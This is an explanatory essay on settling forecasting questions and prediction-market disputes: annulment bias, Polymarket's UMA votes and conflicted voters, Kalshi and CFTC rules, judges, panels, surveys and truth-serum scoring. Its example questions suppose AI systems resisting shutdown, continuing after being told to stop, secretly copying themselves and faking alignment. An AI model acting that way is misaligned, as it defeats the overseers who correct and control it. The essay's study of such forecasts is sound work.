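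Metaculus annulled one AI question in the 2025 forecasting contest it ran with Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether they could do so through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. Metaculus opened it on 10 January 2025 and annulled it on 30 January, two days before a scheduled snapshot of the forecasts for scoring. By then, 1,298 people had made forecasts. The community forecast was 75%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 60% to 90%.

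That range was wide enough that a result could have shown whose forecasts were better. The question was about ordering coffee and listed the interfaces that counted, yet it lasted less than three weeks. Questions about goals or agency can go wrong in many more ways.

### How annulment distorts a forecast

Annulments waste people's time and can also change the best forecast. For example, they change it if Yes and No are equally likely but staff will annul the question in 40% of the cases where the true answer is Yes and only 10% of those where it is No.

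| | Chance | Share annulled | Chance of being scored with this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| No | 50% | 10% | 45% |

Staff will score the question 75% of the time, and the chance of a Yes among the scored outcomes is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 40%

Suppose forecasters believe an event has a 50% chance of happening, but they are scored only if the adjudicator resolves the question yes or no, and they expect 40% of such resolutions to be yes. They do best by forecasting 40%, because their expected Brier penalty if the question is scored is 0.24 at 40% and 0.25 at 50%. The Brier score therefore rewards an honest forecast of what the adjudicator will record, which here differs from an honest forecast of the event.

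A market that refunds trades after an N/A resolution has the same problem. If a Yes share that pays 100 mana costs 40, the buyer has a 30% chance of gaining 60 and a 45% chance of losing 40. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 18 mana, so the buyer breaks even on average and the price settles at 40%.

More generally, if staff annul a share *a* of the Yes cases and a share *b* of the No cases, then

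odds of Yes if scored = odds of Yes × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

When *a* and *b* are equal, the odds don't change, however many questions staff annul. dreev reached much the same principle while discussing the aliens example, where N/A is harmful because it is more likely if no aliens come. The overall annulment rate alone isn't enough to correct the forecast, because the correction depends on the difference between *a* and *b*.

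An overall annulment rate of 8% can distort forecasts most when the event is unlikely. Suppose every annulled case would have been a Yes. For an event with a 50% chance, the forecast would fall only to about 46%. For an event with a 10% chance, there would be a 2% chance of a scored Yes and a 90% chance of a scored No, so the forecast would fall to about 2%. This matters for alignment questions because sceptics think many of the events that worry alignment researchers are unlikely.

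### Why conceptual questions are prone to this

Annulling unclear questions removes more Yes cases than No cases, because the contested cases are often the ones in which the concept is beginning to apply. One example is the question of whether, by 2030, an AI system will pursue a goal that nobody gave it. If no system does anything that looks like this, staff can answer No without much argument. If some do, the first examples will probably be borderline. A system might keep working after being told to stop, and people would disagree over whether it was protecting a goal, had misread the instruction, or was imitating a story. Staff who wanted to be fair to both sides might well annul the question.

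The resulting forecast would make the forecasters look more sceptical than they are. Someone might cite the 40% as evidence that people doubt AI systems will have goals of their own, when it partly reflects how they expect Metaculus to treat borderline cases. If the question asked whether AI systems would still lack such goals in 2030, annulment would remove more No cases than Yes cases, and the forecast would be too high. Either wording would understate the chance that AI systems will have goals of their own.

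Questions that rely on a benchmark can have this bias even when nobody disputes a concept. The benchmark's maintainers may retire it once most models score near the maximum. If the criteria assume that the maintainers will keep publishing results, the question is most likely to fail when progress has been fastest.

One remedy is to write a default into the criteria, such as resolving No unless the evidence for Yes is beyond reasonable dispute. In the example, the contested Yes cases would then count as No, and the best forecast would fall to 30%. That is further from 50% than before, but everyone gets a score, and the number clearly means the chance of an undisputed Yes.

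Resolving to a percentage can bring the forecast back to 50%. The contested cases make up 25% of the total, 20% where the true answer is Yes and 5% where it is No, so Yes is right in 80% of them. If a Manifold creator resolved every contested case at 80%, a Yes share would be worth 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.50 on average. In a later comment on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, dreev argued for something similar when a creator vanishes, because an unknown answer is different from no answer. In a purely conceptual dispute, though, the two sides may not agree that there is a hidden answer to estimate, in which case a creator who chose 80% would be giving an opinion about agency.

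Forecasters can also put a separate probability on annulment, as the 28 people did with the Kyiv question. Manifold users have proposed "N/A shares" that would let traders bet on annulment within the same market, but Manifold's traders gave the idea only a 5% chance of adoption by the end of 2025. Two people can do this on paper by each writing down the chances of a clear Yes, a clear No and a contested case (say, 30%, 45% and 25%). If their numbers differ substantially, they disagree about what will happen or how the adjudicator will treat it. If their numbers match but they would classify the contested cases differently, their remaining disagreement is about the concept itself.

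## How real-money markets settle disputes

A dispute over a question's wording can cost a trader on Polymarket or Kalshi thousands of dollars, while on Metaculus and Manifold the loser forfeits points or play money. Both real-money exchanges therefore need a verdict even when the wording doesn't settle the question. Kalshi decides disputes itself, and Polymarket sends its hardest cases to an anonymous vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA.

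### From proposal to vote

Every Polymarket market has rules that name a source and an end date and say how to treat edge cases. These rules take precedence over the market's title. Once the outcome seems clear, someone proposes it and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market resolves as proposed and each winning share pays $1. Programmers call this an optimistic oracle. An oracle puts facts about the outside world onto a blockchain, and an optimistic one accepts a proposed fact unless somebody objects in time.

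Polymarket's *Resolution* guide explains that a first dispute resets the process, and someone has to propose an outcome again. If the second proposal is also disputed, the question goes to UMA holders, who debate it on Discord for a day or two and then vote for about two days. They can choose Yes, No, "too early", or an even split in which every share pays 50 cents. A disputed market takes four to six days in all to resolve, and trading continues during that time.

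After the vote, the winner of the dispute gets their bond back and half of the loser's. A disputer therefore stands to gain $375 or lose $750, and if they have no other interest in the market, they should object only when they are more than two-thirds sure of being right. But a trader who will collect $50,000 if the outcome changes would sensibly risk $750 for a 2% chance of changing it.

Each UMA token carries one vote. In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, Devor (2026) reports that voters on the losing side forfeit part of their staked tokens to the winning side. The penalty is meant to keep voters honest, and it works if everyone expects everyone else to vote for the truth. But voters lose tokens for voting against the majority even when the majority is wrong, so a voter who thinks the answer is Yes but expects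 most votes to go to No does better by voting No.

### One per cent or a fifth of one per cent

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the process from public blockchain records up to the end of November 2025. The records contain 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, about one dispute per hundred proposals. Polymarket gave Barron's a figure that sounds much lower, saying that 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote over the previous twelve months.

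The two figures count different things. Most disputes lead to a reset, and the second proposal usually goes through. A vote normally happens only when someone disputes a request for an answer that an earlier reset created, and only 253 of the 1,604 disputes were of that kind. That is about 0.14% of the 182,671 questions with any recorded request, so the study and the company roughly agree. The remaining difference may be because Polymarket's figure covers a later period. Devor counted 354 votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, though Polymarket had also grown.

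Both rates are averages that include many markets whose outcomes nobody contests. On the newest version of the system, the first proposal matched the final outcome in 99.9% of the settled cases from November 2025. A market on whether an AI system has goals of its own would be harder to settle, and its chance of a dispute could be far higher than 1%.

Polymarket can also publish "additional context" after trading begins. Voters are supposed to take it into account, and it may not change the question's fundamental intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from the accounts that created the questions, affecting 1,350 questions. Most came after the request for an answer, but newer versions of the system usually create that request when the market is set up, long before anyone could answer it. When the study matched clarifications to requests, the clarification came between the request and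 the first proposed answer in 83% of the pairs, and later, once settlement was under way, in about 13%. Even an early clarification can hurt someone who has already bought shares based on a different reading. It is unclear from the records whether clarifications prevent disputes or provoke them, because Polymarket tends to clarify questions that were unclear to begin with.

### Voters with bets

Devor examined a random sample of 50 markets that UMA holders had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet.

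*The Wall Street Journal* published its own investigation the same month, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the findings. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power. One in five is far below 36 in 50, but the newspapers used different samples and may have linked wallets to bettors differently. Neither figure should be taken as the true rate, though both show that voters commonly have money on the disputes they decide.

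UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket said that the penalties for voting with the losing side gave voters strong reasons not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they held. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said improvements are coming. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

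A voter known as Scout, whom a UMA voting group removed after allegations of market manipulation, admitted to voting on markets where he had bets. He told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". His defense has some merit, because people who follow a subject closely enough to judge it are often the people who bet on it. Someone who sincerely believes the answer is Yes will both buy Yes and vote Yes, so honest voters as well as crooked ones would produce the match between bets and votes in Barron's sample. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how the same people vote when they have nothing at stake.

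The penalties would probably not stop a dishonest voter with a large bet. Suppose, for illustration, that losing voters forfeited 1% of their stake. Someone with $100,000 of UMA and a bet that pays $50,000 would risk $1,000 by voting for their own side, which would be worthwhile if their vote raised the chance of winning by more than two percentage points. A holder with a tenth of the voting power could easily expect a gain that large. Such a holder would also be less likely to pay the penalty, because other voters want to be in the majority and will notice how the big holders are voting. Lambur's defence is incomplete for the same reason, since subtracting the conflicted votes from the final tally doesn't reveal how many other people followed them.

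All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million when Barron's published its investigation, less than the trading volume of some individual markets. The comparison is troubling even though volume overstates the money at stake by counting a share again each time someone resells it.

### Whether Strategy sold bitcoin in May

Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy that is known for buying bitcoin, would sell any of its holdings by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company reported to US regulators that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, its first sale since 2022.

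By then traders had exchanged more than $60 million on the question. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes how someone proposed No and someone else disputed it, twice, which sent the question to UMA's voters. Those who had bought Yes argued that, under the rules, the answer depended on when the company sold, and its own filing gave dates in May. One of them had staked $19,610 and stood to collect about $200,000.

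Polymarket published a bulletin that favoured the other side. It said neither the company, nor blockchain data, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's period, and added: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." While the vote was pending, Yes shares traded at 12 cents, so traders thought the voters would probably choose No. Two otherwise identical markets with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already resolved Yes without dispute.

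The No side had a reasonable point. If later evidence could always count, nobody could safely resolve such a market as No, because a sale might come to light years later. But people who read only the headline question, which was about selling, would have expected a sale on 28 May to count. The rules could have satisfied both sides by allowing, say, two weeks after the deadline for a sale to become public. Polymarket's bulletin was supposed to clarify the question without changing its intent, but the traders disagreed about whether that intent included public confirmation by 31 May.

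The analyst Eric Conner called UMA's voting "structurally broken" and recommended another exchange, Hyperliquid, where automated news software settles each market from a source named in advance. That would take the decision away from voters who hold bets on the outcome, but it would not have removed this ambiguity. The filing gave both dates clearly, and someone would still have had to choose which one mattered.

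Questions about AI can easily fail in the same way. A company might discover in December 2029 that its model had been hiding copies of itself, and publish the finding in February 2030. Anyone writing a question about whether this will happen "by the end of 2029" should specify whether the behaviour, the discovery or the publication has to occur by then.

### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

In 2025, traders in another Polymarket market bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers, and people disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the first proposed answer was Yes. After nine days and several disputes, the final answer was No.

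Traders exchanged $242 million over the life of the market, more than 57% of it (about $138 million) in the last six days, after the market should have settled. The payout depended on whether the clothes counted as a "suit". Traders could all see the same photographs, so if they had tried Chalmers' test and described the clothes without that word, they would have had very little left to dispute.

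The No side could cite a precedent. In May, UMA's voters had decided in a similar market that a similar outfit was not a suit. Following the earlier decision at least treats like cases alike and gives a vague word a meaning that later traders can look up. It doesn't help the first people to bet on the word, or anyone who hasn't heard of the earlier vote.

The wording of markets about war has caused the same trouble, with more money at stake. UMA holders voted on whether Israel had "invaded" Lebanon in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported that in April 2026 traders put more than $170 million through markets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, and that there were again doubts about whether the contracts could settle cleanly. By June, a market on a peace deal between the two countries had reached $345 million.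 It required a "permanent" peace, but the governments had agreed to an interim deal, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*.

"Permanent" is an especially bad word for resolution criteria because nobody can tell on the day a peace agreement is signed whether it will last. Question writers would do better to ask, for instance, whether the agreement has an expiry date or makes peace depend on later talks. The word "stable" would cause similar trouble in a question about an AI system's goals, so the writer should specify how many tests the system must pass and over how many months.

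### Kalshi and the federal rules

Kalshi keeps the final say on all its markets. A spokesperson told Barron's that the company avoids disputes by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios". In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She appeared on stage as a guest during Bad Bunny's half-time show, a scenario for which Kalshi's contract evidently had no provision. According to Fortune's *Polymarket* news page, Kalshi called the cameo ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out on it.

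An exchange that finds a contract ambiguous still has to divide the money. It could settle the contract at the last price before trading stopped, which treats the two sides evenly. But if traders expect this, they will partly be forecasting that last price rather than the outcome, and some could profit by pushing it up in the final minutes.

One advantage of Kalshi's approach is that traders know who decided and can complain to a regulator. The investor Nic Carter told the *Journal* that Polymarket should also take responsibility for its rulings instead of leaving them to anonymous token holders. A veteran trader called Domer thinks neither firm has solved the problem and wants much more openness from both. Kalshi's staff may be less likely than UMA voters to have bets on a contract, but they are no better placed to decide what "perform" means.

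Federal rules don't give real-money markets much help in settling disputes. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), registers exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket's newer American platform, which doesn't use UMA votes. An exchange can certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it without prior review, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. The main legal requirement for the contract's terms is that they not leave it readily susceptible to manipulation.

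On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule mostly concerns which subjects contracts may cover. The CFTC may ban contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal conduct if it finds them contrary to the public interest. According to the law firm Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, under the version proposed in June, a contract "involves" one of these activities if its settlement depends on something that happens in the activity itself. A contract's resolution criteria therefore help determine whether an exchange may offer it.

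The June version also favoured some kinds of evidence. *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists final scores and settlement on objective data verified by a sports league among the points in a contract's favour. No comparable body can verify whether a machine has goals, so an exchange could more easily defend a contract on a published benchmark score, although a benchmark can be a poor proxy for agency.

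None of this settles what Polymarket's international platform should do, though most of the company's trading happens there. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the CFTC may write further rules on how its regulations apply to blockchain-based markets.

### What the price forecasts

A market price is closer to the probability that the adjudicator will say an event happened than to the probability of the event itself, though people often treat it as the latter. The two probabilities can differ a good deal when the question is loosely worded.

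Suppose traders think there is a 90% chance that an AI system will resist being shut down before 2030. They also think that if it does, there is only a 70% chance that the adjudicator will accept the incident as meeting the criteria. If the adjudicator never says Yes by mistake, a Yes share that pays $1 is worth

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

or 63 cents. (A 5% chance of a mistaken Yes when nothing has happened would add only half a cent.) A newspaper that reported a 63% chance of an AI system resisting shutdown would be 27 points below what the traders believe. Someone who agreed with them about AI but ignored the adjudicator would see a share worth 90 cents on sale for 63, and buy a bargain that didn't exist.

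Once everybody knows what happened, the price depends only on how traders expect the adjudicator to rule. Strategy's filing showed whether the company had sold bitcoin in May, so the 12-cent price of Yes after the filing reflected traders' forecast of the vote.

Devor describes another case, a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. When reporters asked Trump that month whether he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, he said "I have," but Chinese state media never confirmed a call. The price of Yes began to climb on 29 March and reached 96.5%. There was no fresh news about either man, but a UMA holder with roughly a tenth of the vote had announced on Discord that they were voting Yes. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No, with two of the No voters having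 bet on that outcome.

A trader's essay, *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World*, goes further and argues that prices forecast whichever outcome Polymarket wants. The writer was not neutral, having held positions in two markets whose rulings they found frustrating. The claim is also too strong, since UMA's voters don't always do what the company would like. In 2024 they decided that Barron Trump had not been involved in a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, and Polymarket publicly questioned the decision (DL News, *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token*). But traders clearly do watch the company's bulletins, and they have good reason to.

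A single price or forecast can hide what two people with a conceptual disagreement disagree about. One person might give the event a 90% chance and think there is a 70% chance that the adjudicator would accept it, while the other gives the event 63% and is certain that the adjudicator would accept it. Both would pay 63 cents, so they would have no reason to bet against each other, even though they are 27 points apart on how AI systems will behave. Another pair might both give the event 90% but put the chance of acceptance at 70% and 20%. Their prices would be 63 and 18 cents, and they could bet heavily against each other without disagreeing about AI.

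The answer may also teach them less than they expect. Suppose the first person learns only that the market resolved No. There was a 27% chance that the event would happen and the adjudicator would reject it, and a 10% chance that it wouldn't happen. The probability that the event happened anyway is

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.10) ≈ 73%

so a No takes them from 90% down to 73%. Had they been certain that the adjudicator would recognise the event, it would have taken them to zero. The adjudicator's judgement is one more auxiliary assumption, and each person should write down a probability for it before they bet, next to their probability for the event. They can then look at the incident itself when the question resolves, and work out which of their two numbers was wrong.

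## Choosing judges when no outside fact decides

There may be no outside fact that settles a question such as "Did this system have a goal of its own?", even if people can read every log the system produced. To score forecasts on such a question, they have to agree on a judge, preferably before anyone forecasts. The judge can be one person, a panel, a survey of experts or a language model. Some schemes avoid the need for a judge by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

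### A named judge

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, Ben Goldhaber and Elizabeth Van Nostrand tested whether forecasters could predict one researcher's conclusions. The researcher was Van Nostrand, who was known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. As *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes, she picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe, and added one about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that Britain's legal climate had favoured industry more than the Continent's. No statistic settles that claim, but someone can read about it and form a view.

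The judge spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down an initial estimate. Forecasters then predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research, and posted their sources and reasoning. She used a random number generator to choose which claims to research, and researched eight in six hours. Nobody knew which claims would be chosen, so forecasters had a reason to work on all of them. With the same method, a judge with time to research ten claims could get forecasts on a hundred, although the organisers would have to raise the rewards to match.

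The organisers gave Van Nostrand the forecasters' notes with the predictions and opinions removed, so she could use the sources without seeing the conclusions. Once she had settled on an estimate, she could read everything and revise it, but she never did.

The 19 forecasters, recruited through a mailing list, predicted Van Nostrand's judgments well. Their combined forecasts averaged −0.5 on a logarithmic score, roughly what someone gets for giving 70% to an event that happens. Her own three-minute estimates averaged about −4, equivalent to giving 5% to an event that happens. A group of paid online workers also scored about −4, but they had less experience and put in less effort. Using the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Most of the benefit came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been worth the money.

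Van Nostrand then spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and estimated them again. Her answers were consistent, but a judge with a consistent bias would pass the same check. Forecasters also have to learn a judge's standards, as those forecasting Scott Alexander's image bet found.

A named judge suits two people who trust the same person and can't guess the verdict in advance.

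### Predicting an opinion

The main objection to relying on judges is that forecasters end up predicting somebody's opinion when they wanted to know about the world. It came up in an online argument in late 2023 about which AI risks society would address without help from researchers who worry about human extinction. One participant proposed a question about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training while hiding other aims. The question was whether Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who studies this risk, would believe in January 2030 that researchers worried about extinction had achieved at least half of the total reduction in it. The proposer put the probability at 60%.

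The other participant declined. They were less interested in predicting opinions, would have had to learn more about how Hubinger thinks, and preferred questions about large outcomes in the world, such as how strict regulation would become. The complaint is reasonable, because someone could score well on the question by reading everything Hubinger writes, without learning much about AI.

But the two were arguing about what would happen without those researchers, which nobody will ever observe. The proposer made this point about a market the other had already set up on real events. The other replied that predicting a world without the researchers had little value, since the researchers would almost certainly get involved, and by then the two no longer agreed on what question they were disputing.

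The question's wording was also ambiguous. The proposer wrote that the risk had to be "at least 50% higher" without the researchers, then gave an example in which 5% had to become more than 7%. But 50% more than 5% is 7.5%. The 7% is instead halfway between 5% and 9%, the risk in the example if nobody did any work. Hubinger would have had to guess which threshold the proposer meant.

A judge's opinion can carry information about the world if the judge must do some work that might change it. Van Nostrand's experiment gives modest support for this. Her considered estimates were often ones that she had thought unlikely after three minutes, which suggests that the research changed her mind, and forecasters who had done some of the same research saw the changes coming. (They had also supplied some of her sources, so they may partly have predicted their own influence.)

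Suppose someone thinks it 70% likely that the researchers really achieved half the reduction. A careful judge might say Yes 80% of the time if that is true and 20% if it is false. The person should then put the chance of a Yes verdict at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and a Yes would raise their confidence in the claim to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%. A judge who will say Yes regardless is easier to forecast, but the verdict gives no evidence about the claim.

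A better question about Hubinger would therefore specify the work he does before giving a verdict. He might spend ten hours on the strongest case each side can write, and publish his reasons with his verdict. He should also write down his opinion before he starts. In a purely conceptual dispute, the verdict can show only how the arguments strike a careful reader, but that may be useful to people who can no longer take in each other's arguments.

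### A panel

If the two sides can't agree on one judge, each can appoint its own. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts rapid progress in AI, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor did this when Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, and the loser's money goes to a charity the winner chooses.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules of his bet with Kapor. The two of them sit on a committee of three and together choose the third member, someone with a middle-ground position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses for them. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete against the computer. Each judge then chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, so a single trial includes 24 hours of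 interviews. A session has at least three trials.

The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three human candidates. The second condition stops a computer from passing just because the judges call everyone human.

Much shorter tests don't count. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. In 2014, some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, but Kurzweil was unimpressed and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

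The bet was still undecided in October 2025, when forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave a computer an 85% chance of passing. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance of winning. The Manifold market resolves only when the Long Now Foundation names a winner, so traders have to forecast the committee's decision as well as the technology.

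The committee has a lot of discretion. The rules don't say, for instance, how many of the three trials the computer must pass or what happens if the committee is deadlocked. In the comments on another market, *AGI When?*, one trader wondered whether the committee would want more evidence than two judges out of three. The bettors can change the rules if they prove unfair, unworkable or untrue to Turing's intentions. That seems wise for a bet lasting 27 years, but it also gives the bettors more to disagree about.

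A panel's question can also go out of date. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge, the field largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. The committee may reach a fair verdict in 2029 on a question that few people still argue about.

If each side's appointee votes for that side, the third member decides alone, and the panel works like a named judge with two advisers. The panel is still useful when the sides distrust each other, because each has someone on it who can object to a misleading instruction or a badly chosen judge. Two people arguing about whether a system has goals could copy the committee but should probably give it a year or two rather than 27 years.

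### A survey of experts

A question can also resolve according to a future poll. One example is "In 2030, will most philosophers of mind who respond to the poll say that some AI system has goals of its own?" The writer has to name the poll or promise to run it, and specify the wording and whom to invite. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020, but a question that depends on the next survey in the series needs a fallback in case that survey leaves the item out.

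A poll's result can change with who is invited, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40% of philosophers and 70% of AI researchers would answer Yes. The overall share answering Yes would be 46% in a poll with four philosophers for every researcher, and 55% in a poll with equal numbers, so the mix of invitees would determine whether it passed 50%. The result also varies by chance. If opinion is evenly split, the share answering Yes in a random sample of 100 people will typically be between 40% and 60%, so it is safer to ask forecasters to predict the percentage than to ask whether it will pass 50%.

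Surveys work well for disputes about whether an argument will persuade people, and for people who would update their views if their peers did, as many of FRI's participants would. They work poorly for anyone who thinks the whole profession is confused, since that person can forecast the poll accurately and still think so.

### Paying for honest answers

A survey gives people little reason to think hard or be candid, and an AI researcher might prefer an answer that suits an employer. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then earns

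log(actual share who gave it / average share people predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. This rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

It works because people's own views are evidence about what others think. Suppose a large group of experts studies whether a system has a goal, and beforehand they all think it equally likely that 60% or 20% of them will say Yes. An expert who decides Yes then gives the 60% case a probability of 75%, and so expects 50% of the group to say Yes. An expert who decides No gives the 60% case a probability of one in three and expects 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores, using base-10 logarithms, are as follows.

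| | If 60% say Yes | If 20% say Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for Yes | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| Score for answering Yes | 0.150 | −0.257 |
| Score for answering No | −0.147 | 0.104 |

An expert who believes Yes expects 0.75 × 0.150 − 0.25 × 0.257, or about 0.05, for answering Yes, and about −0.08 for answering No. An expert who believes No expects about 0.02 for answering No and −0.12 for answering Yes, so both expect to do better by answering truthfully.

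Honest answers score best only if the group is large, its members start with the same expectations, and each expects the others to be honest. Members must also be unsure how the group will answer. If a recent poll has convinced everyone that 40% will say Yes, and 40% do say Yes, both answers score log 1, which is zero, and the incentive to be honest disappears. Philosophers in rival camps may not meet these conditions, because someone who thinks the other side is muddled won't treat their own view as evidence of what others believe.

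*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Frank and colleagues that found that the serum made people more honest in online surveys. It also describes a related method, choice-matching, which bases a person's score partly on the predictions of others who chose the same answer. People should then do best by answering honestly, because they would expect those who share their view to predict well. Tests of such schemes have had mixed results overall, according to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023).

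The name "truth serum" is misleading because the method can at best reveal what people think. It could improve a survey about agency if respondents had reasons to distort their answers, but it couldn't show whether the majority was right.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and Monrad's team wants forecasts of things nobody can observe, such as how many Covid deaths a mask mandate would have prevented. They split forecasters with strong records into two groups that work separately, and reward each person for getting close to the other group's median forecast.

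They illustrate the incentives with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each write zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could win by all writing zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will arrive at the same figure, they have to do it too in order to win.

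Forecasters can still score better by reporting something other than what they believe. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic does better by copying its optimism, and one who has read an obscure article that the other group won't have seen does better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy, because if each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Forecasters might also be lazy or have a friend in the other group, so the organisers need to monitor their reasoning and keep each group's membership secret.

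To test the method, the researchers had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly offered each person a chance to win a prize for accuracy, a chance to win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, or entry into a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On a standardised error measure where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for accuracy, −0.52 for matching and −0.34 for the lottery. Rewarding matching therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, though it did slightly worse on a measure that used the whole range of each forecast.

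This is encouraging, but the people in the matching group were predicting superforecasters, not each other, and the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes. The matching group's incentives therefore still depended indirectly on the truth. The study can't show what would happen if nobody in the chain expected to be scored against the facts.

The researchers then had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate American Covid deaths under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The teams' estimates converged, and the researchers think the teams' recommendations hold up well in hindsight. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging which questions are most informative. Two people looking for a crux could use it for the second purpose.

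The method is less suitable for the conceptual dispute itself, because it relies on careful people converging. If one group's median is 80% that a system has a goal and the other's is 20%, then forecasters who predict the other group's sincere view will swap numbers. If they expect the swap, they will look for a number that both groups might choose, most obviously 50%, and the result would look like agreement. The method works better for empirical questions once people have separated them from the conceptual ones, including questions about what would have happened otherwise, like the one about deceptive alignment.

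### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan and his co-authors designed a market that pays people without ever learning the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. When it does, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome, because the last person has seen the most information. Someone who moved the forecast from p to q earns

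r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where r is the last forecast. A person who raised it from 50% to 60% would earn 0.044 in base 10 if it finished at 80%, and lose 0.009 if it finished back at 50%. The last few people get a flat fee, because too few others came after them to dilute their influence on the final number.

Paying people for agreeing would reward them for making each other overconfident, although it would be simpler. If two people both say 50%, each scores log 0.5, or −0.30. If one says 90% and the other 95%, the first gets a better score, about −0.09, even though they agree less closely. Srinivasan and colleagues show that the temptation to be overconfident fades when enough people with information of their own come later. If everyone just repeats the starting forecast, they all earn nothing because nobody has improved on it.

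They prove that everyone being honest is then an equilibrium, meaning no one can gain by lying if the others tell the truth. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, don't mind risk and share the same starting beliefs. It also assumes that each person's evidence is somewhat informative but never overwhelming, that different evidence always leads to different forecasts, and that people's evidence is independent given the true answer.

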